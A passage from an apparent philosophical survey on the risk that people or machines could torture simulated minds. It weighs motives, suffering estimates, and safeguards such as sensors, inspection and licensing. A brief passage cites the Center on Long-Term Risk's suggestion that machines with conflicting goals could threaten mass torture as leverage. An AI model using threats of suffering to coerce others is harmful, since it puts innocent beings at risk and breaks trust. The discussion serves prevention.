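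Sadism might also have no evolutionary purpose, as Manon Gouiran pointed out to Buhler. Buhler replies that almost everyone has weak forms of it, which would be surprising if they were random variation. But a trait can be widespread because it accompanies something useful. For example, understanding what hurts other people is useful and may be enough to make cruelty possible.

If any of these explanations is right, evolution gave people a desire that they feel whether or not it still serves its original purpose. Hurting a simulated prisoner deters nobody if nobody else knows about him, but a simulator with human instincts might still want to do it, just as people enjoy sugar they don't need.

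### Lem's toy kingdom

In Stanisław Lem's story "The Seventh Sally", from *The Cyberiad* (1965), the robot inventor Trurl meets a tyrant whose people have deposed him and left him on an asteroid. The tyrant asks for his throne back. Trurl doesn't want to inflict him on anyone real, so he builds a miniature simulated kingdom in a box, with towns, armies and rebels, and gives the tyrant the controls. When Trurl boasts about this at home, his friend Klapaucius is horrified.

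Trurl protests that the subjects are only a model and that he programmed everything they do. Klapaucius answers that Trurl's imitation is so perfect that nothing distinguishes it from the real thing. He says that to suffer is to behave like a sufferer. The two hurry back to the asteroid and find that the tiny subjects have escaped, built a civilization on its surface, and shot the tyrant into orbit as a moon.

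The story shows how somebody who wants nobody to suffer could build a torture chamber. Trurl meant to protect real people by giving a cruel man a harmless outlet, and a posthuman government might try the same with its own sadists. More realistic victims would make a better outlet, but they would also be more likely to suffer. Trurl's tyrant may not be a sadist in Buhler's sense, though. If he wanted only to rule and be feared, unconscious subjects would have served him just as well.

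But a story can't show that the subjects feel anything. Lem makes us believe in them by describing them as we would describe people. Klapaucius's test is also too easy to pass, since a video-game prisoner with an actor's recorded scream behaves like a sufferer until the recording ends. The test is more plausible for an imitation that never fails however long and closely we examine it, but philosophers disagree about whether such an imitation would have to be conscious. The happy ending is also a poor guide to what would happen in a simulation, because Trurl's subjects could climb out of their box. A simulated rebel could not leave the computer unless the computer was connected to something outside, and the simulator could pause him before he finished his plan.

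### Hell as a public service

A person doesn't have to be cruel to want to punish someone. Many people believe that those who do terrible things deserve to suffer, even when this neither reforms them nor deters anyone else. Philosophers call this view retributivism, and some defend it. A posthuman who held it could punish a simulated person for as long as the computer runs, which no human court can do.

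*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries about eternal punishment. Some respondents agreed that if there were no hell, people ought to make one where the wicked would suffer terribly without end, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. People who gave all three answers made up 11% to 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

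Requiring three answers excludes some people who clicked without reading, though probably not all of them. A larger problem is that respondents only had to agree with the idea, not act on it. Someone who was taught as a child that God runs a hell may endorse one out of loyalty to the doctrine, but might feel differently if she had to design the fires and listen to the screams. Even if nine in ten of the people who gave all three answers would refuse to do that, the rest would still be more than 1% of the respondents in each country.

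In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), some civilizations record people's minds and send the wicked to virtual hells when they die. Others consider this barbaric, and the two sides fight a virtual war over whether the hells should continue. Two academics, Prin and Chay, enter the hell of their own species to collect evidence against it, and only Prin gets out. A politician who defends the hell believes fear of it keeps the living in order. A rich businessman makes money by housing the computers that many of the hells run on.

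Banks shows that nobody in such a system has to be a sadist. The politician wants order, the businessman wants an income, and the voters want justice. Banks also exposes a flaw in the politician's argument. An empty hell would deter people just as well if they were convinced it was full, unless the living could visit and check. Anyone who insists on filling it must want the suffering for another reason, presumably a belief that the dead deserve it.

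The novel isn't evidence of how likely any society is to build such a place. It also assumes that the prisoner in hell is the person who committed the crimes. That is plausible for a complete recording of a brain, at least on some views of personal identity, but much less so for a dictator whom posthumans reconstruct from newsreels and letters. Like the reconstructed great-grandmother, he would probably be a new person, so torturing him would punish an innocent man for massacres he only seemed to remember.

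Most retributivists have a further reason to reject an eternal hell, because they think a punishment should be proportionate to the crime. A tyrant can kill only a finite number of people, and an endless punishment will eventually exceed any finite amount of harm. A consistent retributivist could still approve of a very long sentence.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Someone who uses torture as a threat may hope never to carry it out. The philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 paper "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" gives an example. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battle station on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The group has just created an exact duplicate of him on Earth, in a replica of his station, and the duplicate is reading the same message. The philosophers will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and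 torture him if he doesn't.

Dr. Evil doesn't care about anybody but himself, so he would ignore a threat to someone else. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway:

1. Dr. Evil and the duplicate have the same memories and experiences, so nothing either of them can see or remember tells him which one he is.
2. A person who knows that two people in his world are in situations that feel exactly alike should be equally confident of being either. Dr. Evil should therefore think there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate.
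3. If he is the duplicate and refuses, the philosophers will torture him.
4. Refusing therefore gives him an even chance of torture, and he would rather surrender than take that chance.

Elga's duplicate is flesh and blood, but a brain emulation would do equally well if it received the right signals and could be conscious. Emulations would also make it easy to produce more duplicates. Let W be the value to Dr. Evil of winning, P how bad it would be for him to surrender and go to prison, and T how bad it would be to be tortured. Count good treatment for a duplicate as zero. With n duplicates, he has one chance in n + 1 of being the original, and the two choices are worth:

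refuse: (W − nT) ÷ (n + 1)

surrender: −P ÷ (n + 1)

He should refuse only if W + P is greater than nT. With one duplicate, avoiding prison and winning would together have to matter more to him than avoiding torture, and with a thousand duplicates, more than a thousand times as much.

Brian Weatherson objected in 2005 to the step that assigns equal probabilities. If we know that a coin is fair, we know that the chance of heads is a half, but Dr. Evil has no evidence at all about which of the two he is. Weatherson thinks it can be reasonable to respond to this kind of ignorance by having no precise probability. This is a good objection to the 50%, but Dr. Evil still has to take the possibility of torture seriously unless he can find some reason to be nearly certain that he is the original.

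He might do better to doubt that the philosophers will do what they say. Torturing the duplicate after he fires his weapon wouldn't bring the Earth back, and most philosophers would find it distasteful. The threat works only if he believes that they have bound themselves in advance to carry it out. He could also make it a rule never to give in to such threats. If he could convince the philosophers that he would keep to this rule, they would have no reason to make the duplicate.

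Elga's story also shows that decent people might have a motive for torture, since the philosophers are trying to save the world. They torture nobody if their threat succeeds, but if it fails, they torture a man who has existed for a few minutes and hasn't harmed anyone, however wicked his memories are. They might not need to create him, because a false message would frighten Dr. Evil just as much if he believed it.

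Threats can also exploit kindness. A simulator might announce that she will torture a million people unless a neighbouring civilization gives up some territory. This might work on a civilization that cared about strangers, though not on Dr. Evil. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that machines with conflicting goals could cause great suffering in this way even if none of them wanted it. Carrying out a failed threat leaves both sides worse off, so both have a reason to reach an agreement first, but human beings have the same reason to avoid wars and often fail to.

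### Would these motives survive?

We have fairly good reasons to expect posthumans to be less cruel than we are. *What is malevolence?* describes research in which even people with strong dark traits rated those traits as more unlikeable than likeable. If they could edit their own minds, some of them might gladly remove their desire to hurt people. Posthumans would also have many ways to relieve boredom without being cruel, and parents who could choose their children's characters would rarely choose to make them sadistic.

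But the ability to edit one's desires helps only people who want different ones. The overview also notes that some people approve of their own cruelty. They would have no reason to remove it, and might use the same technology to make it permanent. The same is true of the desire to punish. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that people who are certain of their cause may endorse their hatred even after careful reflection. Someone who thinks that sinners deserve to burn regards this as a moral belief and may see any weakening of it as corruption.

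Better self-control could even make matters worse. The most common test for psychopathy covers one group of traits that includes cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another that includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann argue that people who score high on the first group and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both. A patient sadist can hide what he wants to do for decades, until he is in a position to do it, while an impulsive one gets into fights and goes to prison.

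Althaus and Baumann add that malevolent people, meaning those with very strong dark traits, often rise to power. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and suggest that such people seek power more eagerly than others and with fewer scruples. *What is malevolence?* reports that in one analysis of 16 samples, about 4.5% of adults met a test's criteria for psychopathy, compared with 12.9% in groups of managers, executives and some other professionals. It also reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of dark traits in general.

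This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Politicians differ from students in age and much else. Althaus and Baumann warn that historians may find more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that ideology and political instability may matter more than personality. The evidence also concerns narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy much more than sadism. Sadists seem to want dominance and status, but perhaps only because sadism tends to occur with the other three traits. A narcissist who ruled a posthuman civilization might fill its computers with simulated admirers and have no interest in hurting them.

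A sadist might not need political power, however. Human sadists need power because their victims can run away, fight back or call the police. A simulated prisoner can do none of these things, so a private citizen with a computer the size of a sugar cube could do what once took a dictator. Political power would mainly protect the sadist from anyone who wanted to intervene. Althaus and Baumann's worst case is a dictator who never dies and controls everything, so nobody can restrain his cruelty.

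It is also unclear how many victims a sadist would want. *What is malevolence?* lists as an open question whether powerful sadists would create suffering that they couldn't observe. A sadist who wanted to watch would have time for only a few victims, unless she expanded her attention along with the rest of her mind. A punisher who cared only that the guilty suffered wouldn't need to watch, so this limit wouldn't apply. Buhler thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would cause suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism.

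Posthuman machines might come to desire suffering by accident, even if they had none of our evolved desires. Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a language model that OpenAI was training to avoid text that people rated badly. Because of a bug, the training rewarded the model for producing as much of that text as possible. That mistake was harmless, but a similar one in a powerful machine built to reduce suffering could make it try to increase suffering instead. A machine that was indifferent to suffering could not go wrong in this way, since it would have no goal of reducing suffering to reverse.

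Of the possible causes of simulated torture, threats depend least on sadism, the belief that anyone deserves to suffer, or errors in machines. Even if a society eliminated all three, neighbours who wanted something it refused to give up would still have a reason to threaten to torture simulated people, if they knew the society cared about such people.

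## How much suffering deliberate torture could cause

The victim's body limits what a torturer can do, because a person can faint, go into shock or die. After a death, the torturer also has to dispose of the evidence and find another victim. A simulated prisoner is a program and stored data, so a torturer could avoid all these limits. The total suffering would depend partly on how many people did this and partly on unsettled questions about experience.

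### What software makes possible

The table assumes that the prisoner is an emulated human who is conscious when treated normally.

| What the torturer does | Does it rest on known computing? | What remains unproved about experience |
|---|---|---|
| Copies him | Yes | That identical copies add suffering |
| Runs him faster | Yes | That he suffers more per hour |
| Restores him after death or breakdown | Yes | Nothing further |
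| Erases his adaptation to pain | Yes, if she also erases his memory of it | That an edited mind would go on feeling pain as sharply |
| Raises his capacity for pain | No | That pain beyond the human range is possible |
| Hides him on a private machine | Yes | Nothing further |

Whenever a prisoner died or went mad, a torturer could restore him from a saved version, as Coco's owner does with her digient in Chiang's story. The prisoner would remember none of the earlier sessions, so each one would take him by surprise.

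Copying a digital mind would be as simple as saving a file. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call quick and exact reproduction one of the most basic features of software. Companies already treat AI systems this way. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes instances that exist only for a single task. A torturer wouldn't have to scan anybody, because they could use an illegal copy. According to Gizmodo, Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of brain emulation, has warned that people could bootleg digital minds. The person whose brain was scanned might be living happily elsewhere, unaware that the copy existed.

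Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, a digital prisoner left running over a weekend would experience about five and a half years of captivity.

Removing the prisoner's adaptation to pain is harder. Shulman and Bostrom note that boredom and tolerance reduce our pleasure, and suggest that designers could weaken these limits in digital minds. A torturer might weaken the limits on misery in the same way. The crude method is to restore the prisoner to a state before he got used to the pain, but then he forgets what happened. If the torturer wanted him to remember ten years of torture and still find every day as bad as the first, she would have to understand how brains adapt and change that without breaking anything else, which nobody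 knows how to do yet.

### Cruelty on a private computer

People today can run almost any program they like on their own computers. If this freedom lasts until ordinary computers can run minds, and an AI-driven economic boom makes such computers common, some owners will use them for extreme cruelty, at little expense and with almost no chance of being caught. A simulated prisoner needs no food, makes no noise neighbours could hear, and leaves no body. Laws that protected only AI workers would not cover a prisoner who was a scanned human or animal with no economic value.

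Some people already enjoy putting chatbot characters through gory or harrowing scenes. Those characters probably feel nothing, but people who enjoy such scenes might keep making them with characters that can feel. In the worst case, captive minds would circulate as images of child abuse do now, and a single leaked scan could provide a copy to everyone who wanted one.

The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected private individuals to make few digital minds. Their median estimates were that, ten years after the first digital mind, companies would account for 65% of production, open-source developers for 5%, and a group that included independent individuals for 3%. But some respondents added that copying by users could become the main way of producing digital minds. Copying an existing mind would be enough for someone who wanted to torture one.

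One reply is that people can already buy a hamster cheaply and torture it in private, yet most never want to. This is good evidence that privacy and low prices don't turn ordinary people into torturers, and it suggests that about as many people might torture simulated minds as torture animals now. It is weaker evidence about people who want a human victim, since they currently risk a long prison sentence.

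The hamster case is also a poor guide to how many victims each torturer would have. Somebody who tortures hamsters has to buy them one at a time, and each soon dies, but she could make ten thousand copies of an emulated hamster in a day. Animals may well be the first victims, because scientists will probably emulate animal brains before human ones. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse.

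### A worked estimate

Suppose that a billion people own computers powerful enough to run minds, that one owner in 10,000 is cruel, that each cruel owner keeps 10,000 victims, and that the victims run 100 times faster than life. Then:

1 billion owners × 1/10,000 × 10,000 victims each = 1 billion victims

1 billion victims × 100 = 100 billion years of torment per calendar year

All four numbers are assumptions. The hardware needed would be large by our standards but not by a posthuman's. Running 10,000 people at 100 times normal speed takes as much computing power as running a million at normal speed. At the highest estimate for a brain, that is 10^23 operations per second, or a hundred of Drexler's sugar-cube computers for each cruel owner. At the lowest estimate, each owner would need only a tenth of one cube.

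By Bostrom's figures, all the humans who have ever existed have lived about 5 trillion years in total. The torturers in the example would produce as many years of torment in fifty years.

It is less clear that the example would count as an s-risk, since its suffering would have to far exceed even that of farmed animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020. Most were chickens, which live for only a few weeks, so together these animals live well under 70 billion years per calendar year. The torture would exceed that total if running a mind faster really makes it suffer more. Otherwise the torture comes to only a billion years per calendar year, though each would probably be much worse than a year of a chicken's life.

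The total is the product of the four numbers, so making any one of them ten times smaller makes the total ten times smaller. Some of the numbers could be further off than others.

| Change to the example | Victims | Years of torment per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| One owner in a million is cruel | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Each cruel owner keeps ten victims | 1 million | 100 million |
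| Victims run at normal speed | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| One more torturer fills a planet-sized computer at normal speed | about 10^25 | about 10^25 |

The number of victims per torturer matters most, because it has by far the widest range. A sadist who wants to watch might keep one prisoner, while someone with Bradbury's planet-sized computer could simulate 10^25. That single torturer would cause a hundred trillion times as much torment as the other 100,000 combined. So the total depends mainly on how much computing power the worst few people control and whether they want to use it all, and much less on how common cruelty is. The total would be zero if the victims weren't conscious.

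The same hardware can be used to run minds faster or to run more of them. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond ours. A torturer who can run 10,000 victims at 100 times normal speed could therefore run about a million at normal speed instead. If speed added nothing to suffering, someone determined to cause as much as possible could still do so by running more victims.

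### Do identical copies add suffering?

Suppose a torturer runs two exact copies of a prisoner and does exactly the same things to both. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether there are two painful experiences or only one that happens in two places. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. This question is separate from whether the copies are two people, since one person might have two experiences at once.

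Bostrom argues for Duplication mainly by pointing to what Unification would imply. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing somebody would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere whatever we do. Unification would then mean that nobody can cause any pain. It would also mean that your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a state that some distant brain had already been in.

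These consequences are very hard to believe, though a supporter of Unification could avoid some of them by holding that the universe is finite. The only defender of Unification Bostrom found in print was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping them piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, you never seem to move, yet you end up at the other end of the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where a person is, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whoever they belong to.

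Even under Duplication, a torturer can't double the pain just by doubling the hardware. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise. The halves still form one computer running one mind as long as current can cross between them. Once insulation separates them, there are two minds, because each half could respond to different inputs on its own. He argues that there can be a fractional number of experiences if the insulation sometimes lets signals through.

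A torturer might also record every state of a simulated mind during one beating and play the recording back. During playback, each state is read from storage rather than produced by the state before it. If a mind requires each state to produce the next, the playback causes no suffering.

The dispute between Duplication and Unification matters only while copies stay identical, which requires that they receive exactly the same inputs and that the computers make no random choices. A torturer who asked one copy a question and burned the other would have two different victims on either view. In the worked example, Unification would make a large difference only if the owners ran their 10,000 copies in perfect step, which would give them less variety to watch.

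A more practical difficulty is that one program can play many characters. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred virtual friends. *How to Count AIs* proposes counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that test, a program playing 10,000 screaming prisoners might count as a single agent, and that agent might not be in pain.

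### Does running faster mean suffering more?

Shulman and Bostrom think that if a mind experiences thousands of years of life in one calendar year, we should count the thousands of years. Mogensen (2023) gives the most detailed case against this in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. He grants that measuring a pain by how long it feels is intuitive, but argues that on any plausible account of what makes a pain feel long, how long it feels doesn't matter in itself.

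On one account, time seems to slow down in a car crash because our thoughts speed up, which makes outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen argues that thinking faster during a pain doesn't make the pain worse unless the speed also makes it more intense.

Another account treats experience as a series of frames, as in a film, so that more frames per second means more felt time. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter, given that a mind could presumably have continuous experience with no frames in it. It might matter if people are briefly unconscious between frames, because extra frames would then fill the gaps with pain. But this has a limit. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, filling all the gaps makes the pain worse by a factor of at most

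1 + y/x

If conscious frames last 50 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 150, eliminating the gaps would make the pain four times worse. It could make the pain a million times worse only if we were conscious for just a millionth of our waking lives.

Many people find the opposite view convincing because of cases like one Mogensen describes. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death, and a computer then replays her life as a conscious simulation. One run takes under an hour and another takes decades. Every run feels the same to the Simone inside it, so it seems every run must be equally good or bad for her.

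Mogensen thinks this argument assumes its conclusion. To say that the runs feel the same, we have to match each moment of one with a moment of the other. They are very different if we match them by the clock, and matching them by felt time already assumes that felt time is what counts. We also can't accept a matching just because the subject wouldn't notice a difference. A mind with almost no memory couldn't tell one second of steady pain from two, but two seconds are surely worse.

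That last example is persuasive, but measuring suffering by clock time leads to stranger results. Suppose Simone lives for eighty years and has toothache for one week. If a computer simulates her whole life in an hour, that week takes less than a second, so by the clock her toothache hardly matters. If the simulation runs so slowly that the week takes a century, her toothache is more than 5,000 times as bad as the original, although she thinks and says exactly the same things about it. A torturer could then do more harm by running the same simulation on a slower computer. Mogensen doesn't commit to clock time, and gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself. He also admits that the intuition in favour of felt time is hard to give up. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between the two measures as an open question.

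Uncertainty about whether speed affects the amount of suffering doesn't reduce the estimate much. Someone might think the victims are equally likely to suffer 100 times as much per calendar year as they would at normal speed, or only the same amount. She should then expect about 50 billion years of torment, half the original figure. Her estimate would fall to a few billion years only if she were nearly certain that speed makes no difference.

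### Could digital minds feel more than we do?

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being out of given resources than a human can. It could do this by running faster, being easy to copy or having a wider range of feeling. They offer an evolutionary reason to think engineers could exceed the limits of human feeling. A few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having more children, while no single meal or sexual encounter affects those chances as much per second. Evolution would therefore have favored stronger pains than pleasures, but designers could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

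This is a fairly good argument that digital minds could be happier than humans, but a much weaker one that they could suffer more, because it implies that evolution has already made our pain very strong. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more tentatively, that misery "outside of the human experience" might be possible. They argue that a larger, more conscious mind could contain a greater amount even of pain that drives out every other thought, which some people would say is already as bad as pain can be.

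If doubling a mind's hardware more than doubles its capacity to suffer, a torturer with a fixed amount of hardware would cause the most suffering by running a few giant minds. If it less than doubles that capacity, she would cause the most by running a vast number of tiny ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient way to produce suffering.

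Tomasik combines these quantities in a formula:

moral weight = sentience × intensity × duration

Sentience here means the morally relevant complexity of a mind, and intensity is relative to what is typical for that kind of mind. If a human has a sentience of 1 and a fly 0.01, a fly's injury can count for less than a human's even if it is somewhat more intense by the fly's standards. But nobody knows how to measure sentience, so the formula mostly shows what we would need to know.

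Caviola and Saad asked experts what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some respondents doubted that a thousandfold capacity is meaningful, and others saw no commercial reason to build such minds, though a torturer wouldn't need one. Some who took the possibility seriously were thinking of minds that run faster, so multiplying the worked estimate by 1,000 for greater capacity could count speed twice if the estimate already includes it.

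### Reasons to expect less torture

Few people want to torture anyone, so the estimate of one in 10,000 may be far too high. But even at one in a million, the example still has 10 million victims. The rarity of sadists helps more by making it less likely that one of them controls an enormous computer, since most of the possible harm would come from someone with that much computing power.

Convincing puppets, characters that only act out pain, might also satisfy most people who want to hurt someone, and they would probably need far less computing power than emulated brains. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents said of digital minds in general that there may be little reason to make conscious ones on purpose if unconscious systems behave the same way. Even a sadist who wants real pain might be content with a puppet if the seller lied about it. But a well-informed buyer could insist on a scanned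 brain, because a copy of a human brain is the kind of victim most likely to feel pain. Puppets also create a danger, because a player who would be horrified to hurt anyone might torture a conscious mind that she mistook for a puppet.

Most computing power may go to uses other than digital minds. Shiller suggests that spare computing could go into scientific research or better services, such as using 10,000 times more computation to make a slightly better picture. He expects demand rather than hardware to limit the number of digital minds before 2050. He defines digital minds by visible traits such as stable goals and personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. On that definition, he predicts hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, most of them virtual friends, assistants and game characters.

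Even if all of this is true, a great deal of torture would still be possible. The entire worked example needs 10^28 operations per second, a hundred-trillionth of the planet-sized computer's capacity. Typical outcomes are also a poor guide here. Shiller's average is much higher than his median because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of minds, with people inside simulations among the main kinds.

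Digital minds might also have good lives on the whole. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median expert rated digital minds' likely net welfare one point above neutral on a seven-point scale, though 20% expected it to be negative. A good average could make the future worth having, but it wouldn't help the minds being tortured.

### Weighing small chances of vast harm

People usually weigh a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that emulated people would be conscious, a 50% chance that private owners could get hold of them, and a 10% chance that nobody would stop cruel owners. The example then has a probability of 2.5%, and the expected harm is 2.5 billion years of torment per calendar year. These figures are guesses, but a 2.5% chance isn't tiny, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

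Expected-harm estimates become unreliable when they multiply an enormous harm by a tiny probability. If a sadist with a planet-sized computer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, the expected harm is 10 trillion years of suffering per calendar year, 4,000 times as much as in the likelier case. That estimate would imply that we should ignore ordinary owners and consider only him. But nobody has evidence that the probability is one in a trillion rather than one in 10^30, which would reduce the expected harm to about five minutes a year.

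Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky invented. A stranger says he will use magic powers to hurt an unimaginable number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt. Tomasik discusses a reply by Hanson, who suggests that the more people a stranger claims he can hurt, the less likely their fate is to depend on you. If the chance that you can save N people is about k/N, for some fixed k, the expected number you save is about k however large N gets. Yudkowsky objected that someone who reasoned this way might have to keep disbelieving the stranger whatever evidence he produced.

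Hanson's reply works well against threats from strangers, but it gives us no reason to think that simulated torture won't happen. It implies only that any one person's choice is less likely to decide whether it happens. The more likely forms of the risk also depend on things we know exist, such as cruel people and fast computers, rather than on threats invented to get money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. It also takes seriously the objection that we may be clueless about how our actions will affect the distant future, so trying to prevent torture could make it more likely. Some moral views prioritize preventing intense suffering over almost everything else, while classical utilitarians would accept a small risk of it for a large enough chance of a flourishing future.

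It seems sensible, then, to take seriously the probabilities supported by some evidence, and to give very little weight to those somebody has made up, however large the number attached to them. On that basis, the planet-sized torture chamber shouldn't dominate our plans, but a few thousand cruel people with powerful private computers deserve serious attention. On nearly every moral view, their victims' suffering would be terrible. Shulman and Bostrom add that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives, and think that measures against the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue" would be worth having even if humans had to give something up for them.

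## Preventing the torture of simulated minds

Safeguards against torture could work on the simulated mind, on the computer that runs it, or on the computer's owner. Safeguards inside the mind would be the least intrusive, since nobody would have to watch anyone, but they would also be the easiest to remove, because an owner who can edit the mind can delete them.

### Minds that cannot suffer, or can leave

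The simplest rule would be to build no conscious digital minds. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against legal personhood for AI and recommend non-conscious AI, among other measures. If everybody followed such a rule, it would prevent happy digital lives as well as torture. Anyone with a brain scan and a powerful enough computer could also break the rule.

Saad and the philosopher Adam Bradley would allow conscious minds only if we could recognise their feelings. They call their strategy Access, Monitor, Prevent. It permits an advanced digital mind only if a series of small replacements, each preserving how the brain works, could in principle turn a normal human brain into it.

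The test relies on a variant of Chalmers's silicon operation, in which the patient looks at a red apple while surgeons replace at most a tenth of her brain at each step. If the finished silicon brain saw green, her experience would have to change at some point. The surgeons could then switch her back and forth across that point, and the apple would look alternately red and green to her while she kept insisting that nothing had changed. Saad and Bradley find this implausible in a rational person, so they conclude that the silicon brain, if it is conscious at all, has experiences much like hers.

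Once a mind has passed the test, its makers can assume that the brain states that accompany suffering in humans also accompany suffering in that mind. They would monitor the mind for those states and prevent them. The strategy favours brain emulation over machine learning, because a machine-learning system is unlikely to be organised like a human brain.

This is a good defence against unintended suffering, but it could help a torturer. Every mind that passes the test can suffer as we do, and its makers would have a list of the states to avoid. Somebody who stole both the mind and the list could use the list to torture a mind that can almost certainly feel pain.

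Saad and Bradley also consider weakening pain itself. People with a condition called pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant, which suggests that designers could give an emulation something similar. Or they could compress the scale of pain, so that a broken leg still felt worse than a stubbed toe but neither felt very bad. People born unable to feel bodily pain tend to be injured often and die young, but a simulator could repair a simulated body at any time. A torturer would have to remove the limit, as the hacker in Chiang's story did with Nyyti's circuit-breakers, or find an older copy made without it. If the limit covered only bodily pain, the torturer could use grief or loneliness instead.

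A simulated mind could have a way to leave, such as a command that pauses it until somebody trustworthy takes over. But the simulation's owner could delete the command, restore the prisoner to a moment before he used it, or tell him that using it would hurt his daughter. The command would be safe from her only if it ran on hardware she didn't control.

In *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019) consider people who have moved their minds into private virtual universes. The other characters there might be sentient, and some might be so alien that a visitor couldn't tell when she was hurting them. They propose requiring every visitor to have an extra sense that detects suffering in the characters she interacts with. This sense would measure the characters' computations rather than their behaviour, since a character could fake a scream. If the reading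 passed a threshold, the visitor would have to stop what she was doing, and the system could stop her automatically if she refused.

This would greatly help a well-meaning visitor. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that a sadist could get around it by watching characters hurt each other, as people watch cockfights, or by ordering one character to torture another. The sensor would not respond in either case, because she would not be causing the suffering directly. They also mention that visitors with sadomasochistic tastes might be a "troubling exception", which understates the problem. In David Chester's experiments, people enjoyed aggression only if they thought the target had suffered, so a sadist might want a sensor that confirmed the suffering.

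An automatic stop could work without showing her the reading, and could respond to severe suffering whoever caused it. But it would also interrupt a simulated funeral, and somebody has to install it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy imagine a superintelligent AI in charge of all these universes, whereas a torturer with her own computer would leave the sensor out.

### Large computers and licensed software

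Governments could inspect large computers, much as they inspect nuclear power stations. Inspection would be most useful against the worst torturers, who would need the most computing power. A planet-sized computer would be very hard to hide, and even a much smaller one would use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.

Inspecting large machines would do less to stop ordinary owners. At the highest estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, each of the 100,000 cruel owners in the worked estimate needs a hundred of Drexler's sugar-cube-sized computers. The table shows what would happen if inspectors stopped all torture on machines above a certain size, and each cruel owner filled one machine just small enough to escape inspection with tortured minds.

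| Largest machine without inspection | Victims per cruel owner, at normal speed | Years of torment per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| One sugar cube | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| A thousandth of a cube | 10 | 1 million |
| A ten-thousandth of a cube | 1 | 100,000 |

Without inspection, the total was 100 billion years of torment, so checking only machines larger than a cube would prevent 99% of it. Preventing most of the rest would require checking almost every computer in that world. If a brain needs only the lowest estimate of computing power, each machine could hold a thousand times as many victims.

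A torturer could also divide her prisoners among many small machines. The machines wouldn't have to be connected, since prisoners in separate cells don't need to meet. Inspectors could track who buys computers, but she could then buy them through other people.

Licensing would limit the number of scanned minds available to torturers. Only licensed laboratories could scan brains, and the software could block scans from running on unapproved hardware, just as games consoles block unapproved games. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue "very tentatively" that society must regulate how digital minds reproduce. Companies and governments that create minds may lack a parent's sympathy for them, so the rules should prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives.

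Locks of this kind would stop casual users, but hackers have broken the locks on many consoles. A single leaked scan would remain available as long as anyone kept a copy. Bostrom and Shulman observe that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

Licensed suppliers could also offer digital actors in place of real victims. Bostrom and Shulman think a contented digital actor may permissibly play a character in agony, as human actors do. They make an exception for "method acting" in which the actor's mind models the character in such detail that the model itself suffers. Contented actors, like other puppets, would not satisfy somebody who insists on a real victim.

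### Laws against cruelty

Legislators could model a law against torturing simulated minds on animal cruelty laws, which protect animals without making them legal persons. A dog can't sue its owner, but the state can prosecute him, take the dog away, and forbid him to keep another. Legislators would also have to decide which programs to protect. If they presumed that any emulation of a mammal's brain could suffer, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove at every trial that the emulation was conscious.

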